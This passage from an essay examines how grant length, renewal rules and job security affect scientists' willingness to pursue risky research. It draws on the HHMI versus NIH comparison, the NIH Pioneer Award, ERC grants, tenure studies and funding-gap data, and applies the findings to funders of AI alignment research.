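A team may instead have a funder that doesn't judge its results at all but might run out of money or change its plans. Let s be the chance that funding survives from one year to the next, with the same three-year limit. Exploring yields

0.34 + 0.62s + 0.62s²

and the known method yields

0.5 + 0.5s + 0.5s²

Exploring is better if 0.12 × (s + s²) is more than 0.16, where s is the chance that the funding survives each year. This happens when s is above about 0.76. At 80%, exploring is ahead, 1.23 to 1.22, and at 70% it is behind, 1.08 to 1.10.

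The sum s + s² is the team's expected number of years after its trial, so the threshold is the same 1.33 years that decided between the two guaranteed grants. Uncertainty discourages this team from exploring only because it reduces that expected time. It would do more harm to a project like the 18-month one described earlier, which had no results until the end. A team with no three-year limit could tolerate much more uncertainty because it might survive for many years, so it should explore if s is above 0.57.

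Under random closure, a team's choice of method doesn't affect its survival, so safe results offer no protection. If s is 0.5, exploring scores 0.805 and the known method scores 0.875. This gap is wider than under strict renewal, where a team using the known method also has a 50% chance of surviving each year, because a funder that looks at results keeps most of the teams whose new ideas work.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) examines how startup investors respond to the risk that later funding won't arrive. An early investor usually needs others to pay for the next stage. If the investor expects them to stay away, the company is worth less today, partly because a potential buyer can offer less to a company with no alternative. The investor may then refuse to fund a sound company. Other investors reason the same way, so money becomes scarce because they expect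 it to be. An alignment funder considering a first grant faces a similar question if it can't pay for the second one itself.

Investors can protect a company from a later loss of funding by committing enough money for several stages at once, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that this gives up the option to stop. If the first stage shows that the idea doesn't work, the founders may spend the rest of the money anyway. The most experimental companies are the most likely to fail early, so committing money to them in advance is especially costly, and investors leave them the most exposed to losing funding later. Investors can finance a coal power plant in full at the start because the technology is familiar, but a refinery for a new biofuel needs pilot tests first, and funding for each new stage depends on the state of the market. Chen's *Financing Risk and Startup Growth* examines the link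 between financing risk and innovation with data on 148,880 American startups.

The cost of committing funds to a research team early depends on what the team can do if its idea fails. The team in the example returns to a method that still produces 0.5 successes a year, so the second year's money is not wasted. An organisation founded around a single idea may have no such method, in which case the funder would have a 70% chance of paying for a second year that produces very little. Letting the team change direction makes a long commitment much less risky for the funder.

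Long commitments may also affect which teams get funded. In another paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who promise to tolerate failure will choose less radical projects, since the promise costs them most when failure is likely. If every investor made this promise, the most experimental projects might get no money. An alignment funder that guarantees five years of funding could likewise become cautious about which teams it funds.

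### The assumptions behind these results

The margins in this example are small, and some of its assumptions favor exploration. One is that the team gets a clear answer after one year. If the team saw only whether the trial succeeded, as Manso's worker does, it would sometimes abandon a good idea or persist with a bad one. Exploring for three guaranteed years would then yield about 1.51 successes instead of 1.58, barely more than the known method. If the trial took two years to produce any answer, the team would need five guaranteed years for exploring to beat the known method. That is longer than the large alignment grants with published terms, and slow answers are a real possibility in alignment because researchers often have to study substitutes for what they care about. A shorter trial would reduce the number of guaranteed years needed.

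The example also assumes that a team produces nothing after it closes. Some alignment researchers could find another job quickly and might be able to take their idea along. If they could resume the same research at once, losing the grant would hardly matter, and they should behave as if they had three guaranteed years. But the new employer may want them to do something else, and a team that took two years to assemble may not be able to move together.

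The example's assumption that all successes count equally is the one most likely to be wrong. If a success with the new method is worth 7% more than an ordinary one, exploring becomes worthwhile even with two guaranteed years of funding. Under strict renewal, 3% more is enough. Nobody can estimate the value of alignment research that precisely, so the example can show whether funding terms push a team toward or away from exploring, but not whether a particular team should explore.

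A rare success may be worth far more than an ordinary one. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance each year of producing a result worth 100 ordinary successes. Its expected value is 2 ordinary successes a year, against 0.5 for the known method, so it is worth trying even on a one-year grant. But a team that tries it has a 98% chance of having no success after a year. A funder that requires a success for renewal would close nearly every team that made the attempt. Extending the grant to three years would barely help, because the chance of having no success would still be 94%. The funder would have to judge the team on the quality of its work instead.

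Funders could instead offer a very large reward for a major result. Manso accepts that a contract might reward a big success in the first period, but expects such successes to be too rare to replace tolerance for failure. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, large enough rewards for major discoveries restore the best level of risk-taking but leave scientists worse off, because most who take the risk get little for their work.

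Large rewards might encourage risk-taking even if no researcher responds to them deliberately. In the simulations in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), selection among labs favoured risk-taking more often when successful risky research earned a larger payoff. The paper also notes that it is hard to identify afterwards which research was high-risk and high-reward. This would be a serious problem for a prize in alignment, where a result's importance may not be clear for years. A team would also still need money for salaries in the meantime.

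## What do comparisons of HHMI and NIH scientists show?

Manso's theory predicts that scientists will explore more if their funder forgives early failures and pays for long enough to reward later successes. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this on biologists by comparing investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who relied on project grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated that joining HHMI led a scientist to publish almost twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations.

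Advocates of funding people instead of projects often cite this result. HHMI investigators clearly did outstanding work, but they were already outstanding when HHMI appointed them. HHMI's terms also differed from NIH's in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

### HHMI's terms and NIH's

In the 1990s HHMI appointed investigators for five years at a time. They kept their laboratories at their universities, but HHMI paid their salaries and gave them research money without requiring them to promise specific results. In return, they had to spend 75% of their time on research. HHMI didn't cover every cost. José Luis Ricón, who critiqued the study in detail on Nintil, found prominent investigators who also held NIH grants.

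The R01 is NIH's standard project grant. Applicants describe a specific piece of work, usually with early data suggesting it will succeed, and a committee they never meet judges it. R01 holders have more freedom than this implies, because researchers often do part of the work before they apply and spend part of the grant on something else. Still, an HHMI candidate submits a broad outline of about 3,000 words, while the sample R01 applications Ricón looked at were more than five times as long.

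The funders differed most in how they treated scientists whose first ideas had failed. HHMI declined to renew 15.5% of appointments at its lenient first review and 28.3% at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that performance affected the second decision much more than the first. Anyone who lost the appointment received phase-down funding for another two years, so a new investigator could count on some HHMI money for seven years, even if nothing had worked in the first five.

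At these rates, about 61% of investigators would pass both reviews and have at least 15 years of support. Ricón puts the median at 16 years. The chance of renewing an R01, by contrast, starts at about 30%, and the money stops when the grant ends. A rejection doesn't always close a laboratory, because the scientist may have another R01 or win a new one for a different project, but it does force the scientist to look for money at once.

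HHMI's schedule resembles the arrangement in the earlier worked example in which the funder ignored the first year's results and judged only the second year's. Investigators had time to learn that an idea was bad and get results from another before they faced a demanding review.

HHMI investigators also got better feedback. Eminent scientists commented on their work at each review, while R01 holders got more limited comments when they applied for renewal. Exploration is worthwhile in Manso's model only when feedback is prompt, so HHMI's feedback might matter as much as its patience.

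### How the comparison worked

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They chose appointments that old because citations take years to accumulate. They compared these scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, such as Pew or Searle scholarships. Panels of senior scientists had picked the prize winners in much the same way as HHMI picks investigators, so they were a far stronger comparison group than typical NIH grantees.

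The prize winners' records were still weaker on average. To correct for this, the researchers used propensity-score weighting. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as publications, past funding and career age, then gave more weight to prize winners whose records closely resembled those of HHMI's appointees than to ones HHMI would probably never have considered.

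Senior HHMI administrators had told the researchers in interviews what the institute looked for. It wanted scientists who had become independent of their mentors, so the researchers counted each scientist's highly cited last-author papers. Biologists normally list the head of the laboratory last. HHMI also wanted scientists who could manage a laboratory, and the researchers used past R01 funding as a rough measure of this ability.

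The study combined the weighting with difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, hypothetically, that HHMI investigators published two top papers a year before their appointment and four a year afterwards, while the prize winners went from one to one and a half over the same period. The investigators' output doubled, but the prize winners' output rose by half without HHMI funding. The estimated effect of HHMI is only the extra growth, which is about 33% (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33).

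Comparing growth in output removes any fixed difference in talent, since a scientist who was twice as productive throughout would show no extra growth. The comparison assumes that both groups' output would have grown at the same rate if HHMI had never appointed anyone. Weighting makes that assumption more plausible, because scientists with similar records at the same career stage should have similar prospects.

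### What changed after appointment

HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison with NIH scientists, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also more often published papers that did better than all their earlier ones.

HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops than the comparison predicted. Azoulay and colleagues defined a flop as a paper that attracted fewer citations, after adjusting for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

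The researchers checked whether the investigators had changed direction by looking at the standard keywords that librarians attach to biomedical papers. The investigators' new papers shared about 10% fewer keywords with their old ones than the prize winners' did. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work. The evidence that they moved into newer fields is weaker. Ricón points out on Nintil that one of the estimates of the keywords' age was not statistically significant, and that the others amounted to about 0.027 years, or ten days.

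HHMI investigators and the comparison group had similar output for the first four or five years after appointment, and the gain appeared only after that. A funder that tried HHMI's terms for three years and then counted papers would have concluded that the terms made no difference. HHMI's first review came at about the time the benefits were beginning to show, so a strict reviewer would have seen the drawbacks of changing direction and little else.

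Alignment researchers may not need as long. An experiment on an existing AI model can take days, while one on mice can take a year. But learning a new subject and hiring people who know it take time in any field. The large alignment grants with published lengths last only two or three years.

### Did HHMI cause the difference?

HHMI chose scientists who were already doing better than the prize winners. Before their appointment, they had published 1.31 times as many papers on average and 2.28 times as many in the top 1%, according to the comparison on Nintil. By the end of the study, those ratios had risen to 1.46 and 2.65. The most successful investigator had 144 papers in the top 1%, compared with 38 for the most successful prize winner, even though there were more than five times as many prize winners.

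Difference-in-differences can correct for a constant gap between the HHMI investigators and the prize winners, but not for one that would have widened anyway. Ricón thinks the investigators' output of top papers was already rising before HHMI appointed them, more clearly than the prize winners' was. He also noticed that the prize winners' output of top papers later declined, which the researchers did not explain.

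He suggests that some prize winners had been lucky. Suppose an HHMI candidate and a prize winner have each published four top papers in the last five years. The candidate normally produces four, and HHMI's interviewers can tell. The prize winner normally produces three but was lucky. Over the next five years, the candidate will probably publish four and the prize winner three, even if HHMI gives the candidate nothing. The prize winner's output would then have fallen by a quarter, and the method would wrongly credit HHMI with a 33% improvement.

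Weighting could make this error worse, because it gives the most influence to the prize winners with the best records, who are the most likely to have been lucky. That might help explain why the estimates differ so much. The 96% figure that people usually quote comes from combining weighting with difference-in-differences. A simpler difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, which would still be a large increase. According to Ricón, the researchers acknowledged that the higher estimate was more vulnerable to trends that had begun before the appointments.

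HHMI also had information that the researchers did not. It interviewed candidates in the later stages of selection, and its judges had presumably read their work. The statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who received an appointment, and Ricón bets that the rest was not random. If the judges could tell who was about to do great work, some of the appointees' later success is due to how they were selected, not to HHMI's support. If HHMI was instead choosing more or less at random among equally good candidates, the model's poor fit would be harmless and would even make the comparison fairer.

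#### The researchers' replies

Azoulay and colleagues relied heavily on the finding that HHMI scientists also produced more papers that fell below their previous standard. They argued that this would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people and taken credit for their achievements.

This argument is weaker than it first appears, because investigators published 39% more papers as well as 35% more flops. Flops therefore made up about the same share of their work as the comparison predicted, which would also happen if scientists used extra money to do more of the same. The top papers are harder to explain this way, because they increased much more than total output. On the headline estimates, an investigator's average paper became about 41% more likely to reach the top 1%.

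The changes in subject are better evidence of exploration than the changes in citations. A lucky scientist's citations may fall back to normal, but luck gives nobody a reason to take up new topics. The researchers could not rule out that HHMI had chosen people who were about to branch out anyway. They thought this unlikely, because before the appointments the two groups had worked on equally novel topics and been cited in an equally wide range of journals. The same kinds of people, and sometimes the same individuals, also sat on the HHMI and early-career prize panels. But the prize panels had met years earlier, so HHMI's judges had a longer record to look at and could have known more without being more perceptive.

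Perhaps adventurous scientists seek out HHMI because they like its terms. The researchers replied that scientists could not apply, since universities nominated them and had very few places to fill. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI wanted and would have nominated their most creative people. HHMI has since let scientists apply directly, so the researchers' reply would not apply to its recent appointments.

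The prestige of an HHMI appointment might also attract citations, whatever the quality of the work. If so, some weak papers should have gained citations too, reducing the share of flops, but that share hardly changed. Azoulay later tested this more directly with Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They examined papers that investigators had published before their appointment, since the appointment could not have improved those. Citations to these papers rose after the appointment, but only slightly and for a short time. Prestige therefore can't account for most of a 43% or 96% increase.

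#### How long is an R01?

Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 grant as lasting only three years. Ricón disputes this on Nintil, writing that fewer than 10% of R01s run for three years or less and that grants that short were already uncommon when the study came out in 2011. He attributes the mistake to the study's use of grants from 1960 to 2002, many of which date from when NIH made shorter awards.

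If he is right, a single R01 lasted about as long as a single HHMI appointment. The finding that HHMI investigators did better still holds, but the likely explanation changes. HHMI renewed more than eight in ten investigators at the first review and gave the rest two more years of money, while a scientist with an R01 had about a three in ten chance of renewal and no phase-down funding. HHMI investigators may have taken more risks because their money was more secure, even though each commitment was about the same length.

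### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

NIH has a program similar to HHMI's, the Director's Pioneer Award. It selects scientists based on a résumé and a broad outline, and gives each about $700,000 a year for five years, compared with about $1 million a year at HHMI. Winners must spend half their time on the research. In its briefing on the program, NIH noted that HHMI supports a whole laboratory and lets its investigators stay with their existing subjects. Pioneers are supposed to do something new. Pioneer funding also ends after five years, while HHMI renews its appointments, which NIH thought might make long and risky projects more appealing.

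NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, to evaluate the 35 Pioneer awards from 2004 to 2006. The evaluators compared the Pioneers with R01 holders who had similar records, random sets of R01 grants that cost the same in total, 39 HHMI investigators from 2005, and finalists who had narrowly missed the award. The finalists are a particularly useful comparison because they had wanted the same money for the same kind of work and had impressed the same reviewers.

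The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate the scientists' best-known papers for impact and innovation. The experts rated 1,923 papers, or about 20 each, and tended to give the same papers high marks for both qualities. The 75th-percentile paper from matched R01 holders scored about the same as the 25th-percentile paper from Pioneers. HHMI investigators scored slightly higher than Pioneers.

Pioneers took longer to publish, but their papers then gathered citations somewhat faster. Half of their papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for the matched R01 holders. A Pioneer's median paper had no more citations than a matched R01 holder's, but the average was substantially higher because a few papers were cited extremely often, as we would expect from exploratory research.

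NIH concluded that Pioneers' research was more innovative and had more impact than R01 research, and that it matched HHMI research once the evaluators adjusted for each group's total support. NIH took the results as a strong reason to continue the program. It also defended R01 grants, arguing that science advances in many ways and needs the breadth they provide.

#### Were the Pioneers better to begin with?

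Before the award, the Pioneers and the matched R01 holders had similar numbers of citations. The finalists had slightly fewer, so the reviewers had chosen applicants who were already cited slightly more. After the award, the finalists' papers resembled those of the matched R01 holders, apart from one exceptional paper, while the Pioneers' papers resembled those of HHMI investigators. Ricón, writing on Nintil, judges that the gap between Pioneers and finalists had grown, as one would expect if the award helped.

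But the reviewers had read the finalists' plans as well as their résumés. The losing finalists might have been equally capable scientists with more conventional ideas. Neither this evaluation nor the HHMI study measured the quality of the initial ideas, so neither can show how much of the later difference came from choosing better ideas.

In an earlier report on the program, 80% of unsuccessful applicants had pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or working without funding. Only 24% had pursued it in full. Most of the research NIH funded through the program would probably have happened in some form without the award, but the award may have allowed scientists to do all of it instead of only the parts another funder would accept.

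The comparison may understate what the award did for its winners. Reviewers sometimes turned down an excellent scientist because other funders would probably support the work, and one rejected applicant already had an R01 application pending on the same subject. Applicants like these would find it easier to continue their work without the award than the winners would have.

The same report includes interviews with 21 Pioneers. Seven had changed their research plans, and six thought their projects had failed. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but the interviews suggest that the Pioneers were taking real risks and felt able to admit failure.

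#### Results per dollar

The Pioneers' advantage disappears if one counts papers or citations per dollar. Together they published fewer than 300 papers with the award. At $700,000 a year, the 35 awards cost roughly $120 million, or more than $400,000 per paper. The evaluators drew 30 random collections of R01 grants with the same total cost, which typically produced about twice as many papers. Most of these collections and the matched R01 holders also earned more citations in total.

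A funder that wants a few breakthroughs should care more about the best papers than about the total. The most-cited papers by Pioneers and matched R01 holders did better than those in the random collections, but Ricón found no figures for top papers per dollar. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether one Pioneer is more likely to make a major discovery than the two R01 holders a funder could support at the same cost.

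### Several differences at once

Each program differs from the others in several ways. The amounts below are Ricón's estimates from 2020.

| | HHMI appointment | Pioneer Award | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one term | Five years in the 1990s | Five years | Three years (Azoulay and colleagues) or about five (Ricón) |
| Renewal | About 85% at the first review | None | About 30% |
| Money per year | About $1 million | About $700,000 | Slightly under half a Pioneer Award |
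| Choice of research | Free | Free, but must be a new direction | A specified project |
| Basis of selection | Mainly the person | Mainly the person | Mainly the proposal |

The extra money could explain some of the results. A scientist who can buy better equipment will probably publish more, even on a short grant with strict deliverables. Investigators' total funding rose by less than the size of an HHMI appointment suggests, because they partly used the appointment to replace other grants. They had 35% more NIH funding than the prize winners before their appointment and 18% less by the end of the study. Still, the prize winners didn't receive an equivalent sum under ordinary NIH conditions, so the study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the freedom.

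The Pioneers had only five years of funding, with no renewal, yet their work was about as innovative as that of HHMI investigators after allowing for total support. Ricón asks whether HHMI is too generous. Five years of freedom may be enough, and the second and third terms may add little. But HHMI's investigators were much younger, and the two programs encouraged different kinds of work. The experts thought HHMI investigators more often used difficult or unproven techniques, while Pioneers did more research with clinical uses. HHMI investigators in the earlier study also took four or five years to pull ahead, so an evaluation of five-year awards could have missed much of the benefit of a longer horizon.

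Feedback is even harder to isolate, because HHMI gave it to the same people who received its money and freedom. If feedback explains much of HHMI's success, a funder could get a large part of the benefit without paying for longer grants, since advice from eminent scientists costs far less than a five-year appointment. But a funder's advice can become pressure, and an institute that promises freedom may still have strong preferences about how people use it. Ricón heard of one investigator who left after HHMI apparently pressed for newer and fancier tools than the research needed, though this is a single second-hand story.

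HHMI investigators also trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison scientists did. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that talented students and postdoctoral researchers with a taste for exploration had sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the investigators' success came from the people who joined them. A new team could attract such people by offering secure jobs, but this advantage would shrink if every team offered them, because all of them would compete for the same recruits.

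The results may also apply only to people with exceptional records. HHMI looked for scientists who had already published a major paper without their mentor, and Azoulay himself has doubted how far HHMI's model could expand. Few alignment researchers have had time to build a comparable record. Giving HHMI's terms to a promising 26-year-old might work well, but neither evaluation tested it.

Ricón wants funders to assign some awards at random. HHMI could, for example, draw lots among the finalists it considers equally good. This would show whether HHMI's terms cause better research, but not which of them matter. To learn that, a funder would have to vary the terms separately, perhaps by giving every winner the same budget but only half of them a lenient first review. It would also need many more than 73 scientists, because a few scientists would produce most of the top papers.

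The funding terms may also depend on one another. Scientists can make little use of freedom to change direction if they face a strict review in 18 months, or of a lenient review if they must finish a fixed list of deliverables. Neither HHMI nor the Pioneer program has tested what a funder would get by copying HHMI's five-year term but keeping annual milestones.

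## Do longer or steadier grants lead to riskier research?

HHMI later lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets scientists take more risk. Myers and Tham found that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, had similar hopes for longer grants. Comparing HHMI and NIH scientists can't test this claim, because the funders' terms differed in too many other ways. Studies that come closer to isolating the effect of grant length suggest that it is small, and that a secure job may matter more. But a gap of only a few weeks between grants can do lasting harm to junior staff.

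Longer grants usually pay more, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of money. Among 222,041 grants to large American universities, Myers and Tham found that an extra year came with about $500,000 more on average. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. A field experiment with real grants would have cost too much, so they asked professors about imaginary ones.

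### What professors say they would do

The survey reached professors in every major field at about 150 of the largest American research universities, and 4,175 active researchers completed it. Each imagined suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length from two to ten years. They then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five: pursuing riskier projects, working faster, moving further from their current work, expanding ongoing projects, and making their results more accurate.

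Because the grant terms were random, the professors who imagined ten-year grants were similar on average to those who imagined two-year ones. Any systematic difference in their answers should come from the grant terms.

Overall, 53% chose riskier projects. Doubling a grant's length raised that share by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It more clearly reduced the share who wanted to work faster, by about four points.

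Professors with and without tenure responded differently, which the average doesn't show. The effect of doubling a grant's length on willingness to take risks was about seven points higher for tenured professors than for everyone else. Since 59% of the sample had tenure, this implies a rise of three or four points among tenured professors and a similar fall among the rest. The fall may be noise, but there is no sign that longer grants made untenured professors more willing to take risks.

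A likely reason is that a grant can last longer than a professor's job. *The national survey of academic researchers* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2026) reports that professors off the tenure track had contracts averaging a little over two years, and that those awaiting a tenure decision had less than three years to go. A professor whose contract ends in two years needs results by then, whether the grant runs for five years or ten. In the earlier worked example, a team needed 1.33 years after its trial to make up for what it lost by exploring. An untenured professor has to fit that time in before the next employment decision as well as before the grant ends.

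Few funders would double the length of their grants. Myers and Tham estimate that changing grant length or amount by 15% to 30% would shift the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

If anything, larger grants made professors favor their existing research. Doubling the amount raised the share who would expand ongoing projects by about two percentage points and lowered the share who would take up less related work by about one, though the second result could be chance given the number of comparisons in the survey. Drug companies had done the opposite with windfalls, exploring more novel drugs. Myers and Tham suggest that professors put large sums into work that is already running because a new line of research may need scarce people, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. The respondents also said they would spend a smaller share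 of a larger grant on other people's salaries and a larger share on their own salary and training.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The professors surveyed didn't have to act on their answers, and random assignment can't show whether they would do what they said. Some may have exaggerated how much risk they would take, but they presumably did so for short and long grants alike, in which case the comparison between lengths still holds. Respondents also had to choose exactly two changes, so their answers show shifts in priorities but not how much risk they would take in total.

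When professors in the same survey rated how risky their research was, some may have counted the risk of not getting funded as well as the risk of an idea failing. Those who spent more of their time raising money rated their research as riskier. Myers and colleagues suggest that ambitious projects may need more money, but also that many of these professors depend on grants for part of their salary.

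Only 3.3% of the people invited finished the survey, and medical schools were underrepresented. The low response rate is less worrying than it looks, though, because respondents closely resembled the other invitees in publications and grants, and the salaries they reported mostly matched public records.

More importantly, the hypothetical grant came on top of the professors' existing funding and salaries. On average, they expected about $430,000 in guaranteed research money over the next five years, and universities paid most of their salaries, so one longer grant would be a modest change for them. The survey included nobody in the position of an independent alignment researcher on a six-month stipend, who has no university salary to fall back on. Another year of funding could change that person's plans much more.

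### Who would want a longer grant?

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Each professor saw a grant of two to five years with a stated amount, and a grant of six to ten years with the amount left blank. The professor filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Myers and Tham then fitted the answers to a simple formula, in which the value of a grant is proportional to

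A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the length in years, and γ measures how much the professor cares about money relative to time. The average γ was about 0.77. The professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, on grants that averaged $780,000. By the same formula, they would accept a cut of about 19% in exchange for doubling a grant's length.

NIH offered a trade of this kind in 2015 through the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which lengthened funding by about 30% and reduced the total by 10% to 20%. The formula implies that an average professor would accept a cut of only about 8% for that much extra time. Some scientists welcomed the stability, and one said it would make it possible to commit to new postdoctoral researchers even near the end of a grant. Others feared that the cuts would force laboratories to lay people off.

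Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms affect who applies more than they affect how the winners work. Different terms would probably attract different people, because the professors differed quite a lot in what they wanted. The fifth of professors expected to care most about time, given their age, finances and attitude to risk, would pay about $71,000 for an extra year, while the fifth expected to care least would pay about $44,000.

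In the survey, professors who were more comfortable with risk cared more about a grant's size relative to its length. A funder that offered longer but smaller grants to encourage bold research could therefore attract more cautious applicants. This is a prediction, because the survey recorded preferences rather than applications. The differences between groups were also moderate.

### Five-year grants from the European Research Council

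The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research. Its main grants give a scientist up to €2.5 million over five years, with a lot of freedom. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) follows more than 8,000 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013 and tests whether winning a grant led to riskier work.

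The study used novelty as a stand-in for risk. A paper counted as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if those journals were usually far apart in subject. The most novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract almost no citations, as you would expect of risky projects. About 14% of applicants had published at least one paper in the top 1% for novelty in the five years before they applied.

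Veugelers and colleagues compared each applicant's record in the five years before and after the application, using the same difference-in-differences method as the HHMI study. Overall, winners showed no statistically significant gain over unsuccessful applicants in their chance of publishing a highly novel paper or a highly cited one. Novelty did increase among scientists within about 12 years of their doctorate, but not among established scientists. The early-career gain appeared whether winners were compared with all unsuccessful applicants or only with those who had reached the final stage.

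Part of that gain came from a decline among unsuccessful applicants. Early-career winners published slightly more highly novel work than before, while early-career applicants who failed at the final stage published much less. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novel work hurt their chances of funding. The applicants had some reason to think so, because ERC panels were less likely to fund people with highly novel papers than people with otherwise similar records. Many would soon face a panel again, since 37% of those who failed to win a starting grant reapplied. If this is why they published less novel work, a competition for long grants can make the losers more cautious while making the winners only slightly bolder.

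The early-career result is fragile. It disappears when the threshold for novelty is the top 5% instead of the top 1%, or with a different measure of unusual references. It also holds in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. The five-year window may also have missed some of the novel work that the ERC funded, because the grants themselves lasted five years and HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead.

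The survey and the ERC study measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, whereas winning an ERC grant led only early-career scientists to take more. The survey varied the length of a grant while the professor's job stayed the same. Veugelers and colleagues compared people who won a large, prestigious five-year grant with people who didn't. They point out that an ERC grant can help a young scientist win a permanent post or a promotion, which an established scientist usually has already. It is plausible that the grant encouraged early-career winners to take risks partly by making their jobs more secure, but the study had no data on employment contracts, so it could not separate the effect of job security from that of the money or the prestige.

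### Research before and after tenure

Tenure increases job security but doesn't necessarily change the length of grants. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after.

The approaching tenure decision clearly affected how much faculty published. Output rose steeply and peaked around the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. Age alone can't explain the pattern, because the trend changed at tenure whether that came six or fourteen years after the doctorate. Tripodi and colleagues also found no similar change among graduates of the same doctoral programs who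 had gone to work in Europe or in government laboratories.

After tenure, about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and about one-third dropped an old one. Almost everyone kept at least one existing line of research going, so people with secure jobs seem to have explored by adding new work without abandoning everything else. The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret on its own, though, since many researchers would start something new in any five-year period.

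Their papers also became more novel by the standards of science as a whole, drawing on more unusual combinations of sources. But a smaller share of them reached the top 5% by citations, and the number of such papers generally fell too. Academics tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure and their most novel one after it.

This pattern would appear if tenure encouraged risk-taking and many of the risks didn't pay off, but also if researchers had used up their best ideas by the time of the tenure decision. Tripodi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Among academics who began a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more often highly cited than papers on their old topics. Changing topics may have been the best response to a subject that was yielding less.

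In the survey by Myers and colleagues, tenured professors also spent about 5.5 fewer hours a week on research and fundraising than professors awaiting tenure, and 3.7 more on administration. The survey compared different people at one moment, but having less time for research may be another reason why highly cited work might decline.

The evidence that tenure caused the shift towards novelty is weaker than the evidence on output. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious jump at the tenure decision, and Tripodi and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. Everyone in the sample had also passed a demanding evaluation lasting several years, so an alignment organisation that offered new recruits permanent jobs without one could not count on the same results.

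HHMI investigators published more hits and more flops, while tenured academics published more novel work but fewer hits. This may be because HHMI's demanding second review rewarded later success, as the best contract in Manso's model does. Tenure removes most of the penalty for failure but adds no large reward for later success beyond promotion, grants and reputation.

### What happens when the money arrives late

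Even a long grant can leave people insecure if nobody knows when the next one will start. Tham, Staudt and colleagues measured how gaps between grants affect people who work in labs in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024). They studied NIH's R01 grants, which they say usually last four or five years. That supports Ricón's correction of the three-year figure in the HHMI study.

Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that NIH renewed, because laboratories that lose their grants may be worse than others, and their staff might have struggled anyway. In about one case in five, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out, and half of these gaps lasted 88 days or more. Some delays arose because Congress often passes the federal budget late, and others because applicants had to revise and resubmit. The researchers linked university payrolls to tax records,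 then compared the staff of interrupted laboratories with those of laboratories whose money arrived on time.

The results depended on whether the laboratory had another R01. In laboratories with only one, a gap made people three percentage points more likely to have no recorded earnings in the United States, and the effect lasted at least five years. In laboratories without a gap, the share of staff with no US earnings rose by about eight points over a similar period. Interrupted laboratories had about eight people on average, so roughly one additional person had no recorded US earnings for every four interruptions. In laboratories with several R01s, gaps had no detectable effect on anyone's employment.

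The burden fell mainly on junior people:

| Staff in laboratories with one R01 | Increase in the chance of having no US earnings |
|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.3 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students | 6.1 points |
| Other staff, such as technicians | 2.6 points |

About half of the people whom the gaps pushed out of American employment had left the country by the 2020 census, including about 70% of the postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Around 87% of the whole group published less afterwards, so most didn't simply continue their research elsewhere. People who stayed in American jobs earned about 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap, so it's unlikely that most had left for better-paid work in industry.

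For many others, the interruption brought forward a departure from university research that would have happened anyway. Immediately after a gap, staff were five percentage points less likely to be working at an American university, but within about two years the difference had disappeared because staff at other laboratories had left too. An earlier departure could still disrupt a project if the person was halfway through an experiment that nobody else knew how to finish.

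Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities and laboratory heads can't cover even a short gap in funding. When a grant expires, the laboratory head often doesn't know whether the renewal will come in five weeks or never, and staff have to decide whether to wait. One scientist described a technician who had found another job by the time the money arrived. Another worked under a union contract that required six months' warning to staff if funding was uncertain, so people could start looking for work before any gap began. The estimates leave out most of this harm, because staff whose grants arrived on time had often worried too.

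Tham and colleagues found little sign that the interrupted laboratories were already weaker in some way the data missed. Interrupted laboratories with one R01 had published slightly more than the others beforehand, and the results held after adjusting for how many times each laboratory resubmitted its application. Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect, which also suggests that the shortage of money was the cause. The results probably understate the effect of cancelling grants outright, as US agencies did in 2025, because every laboratory in this study eventually got its money.

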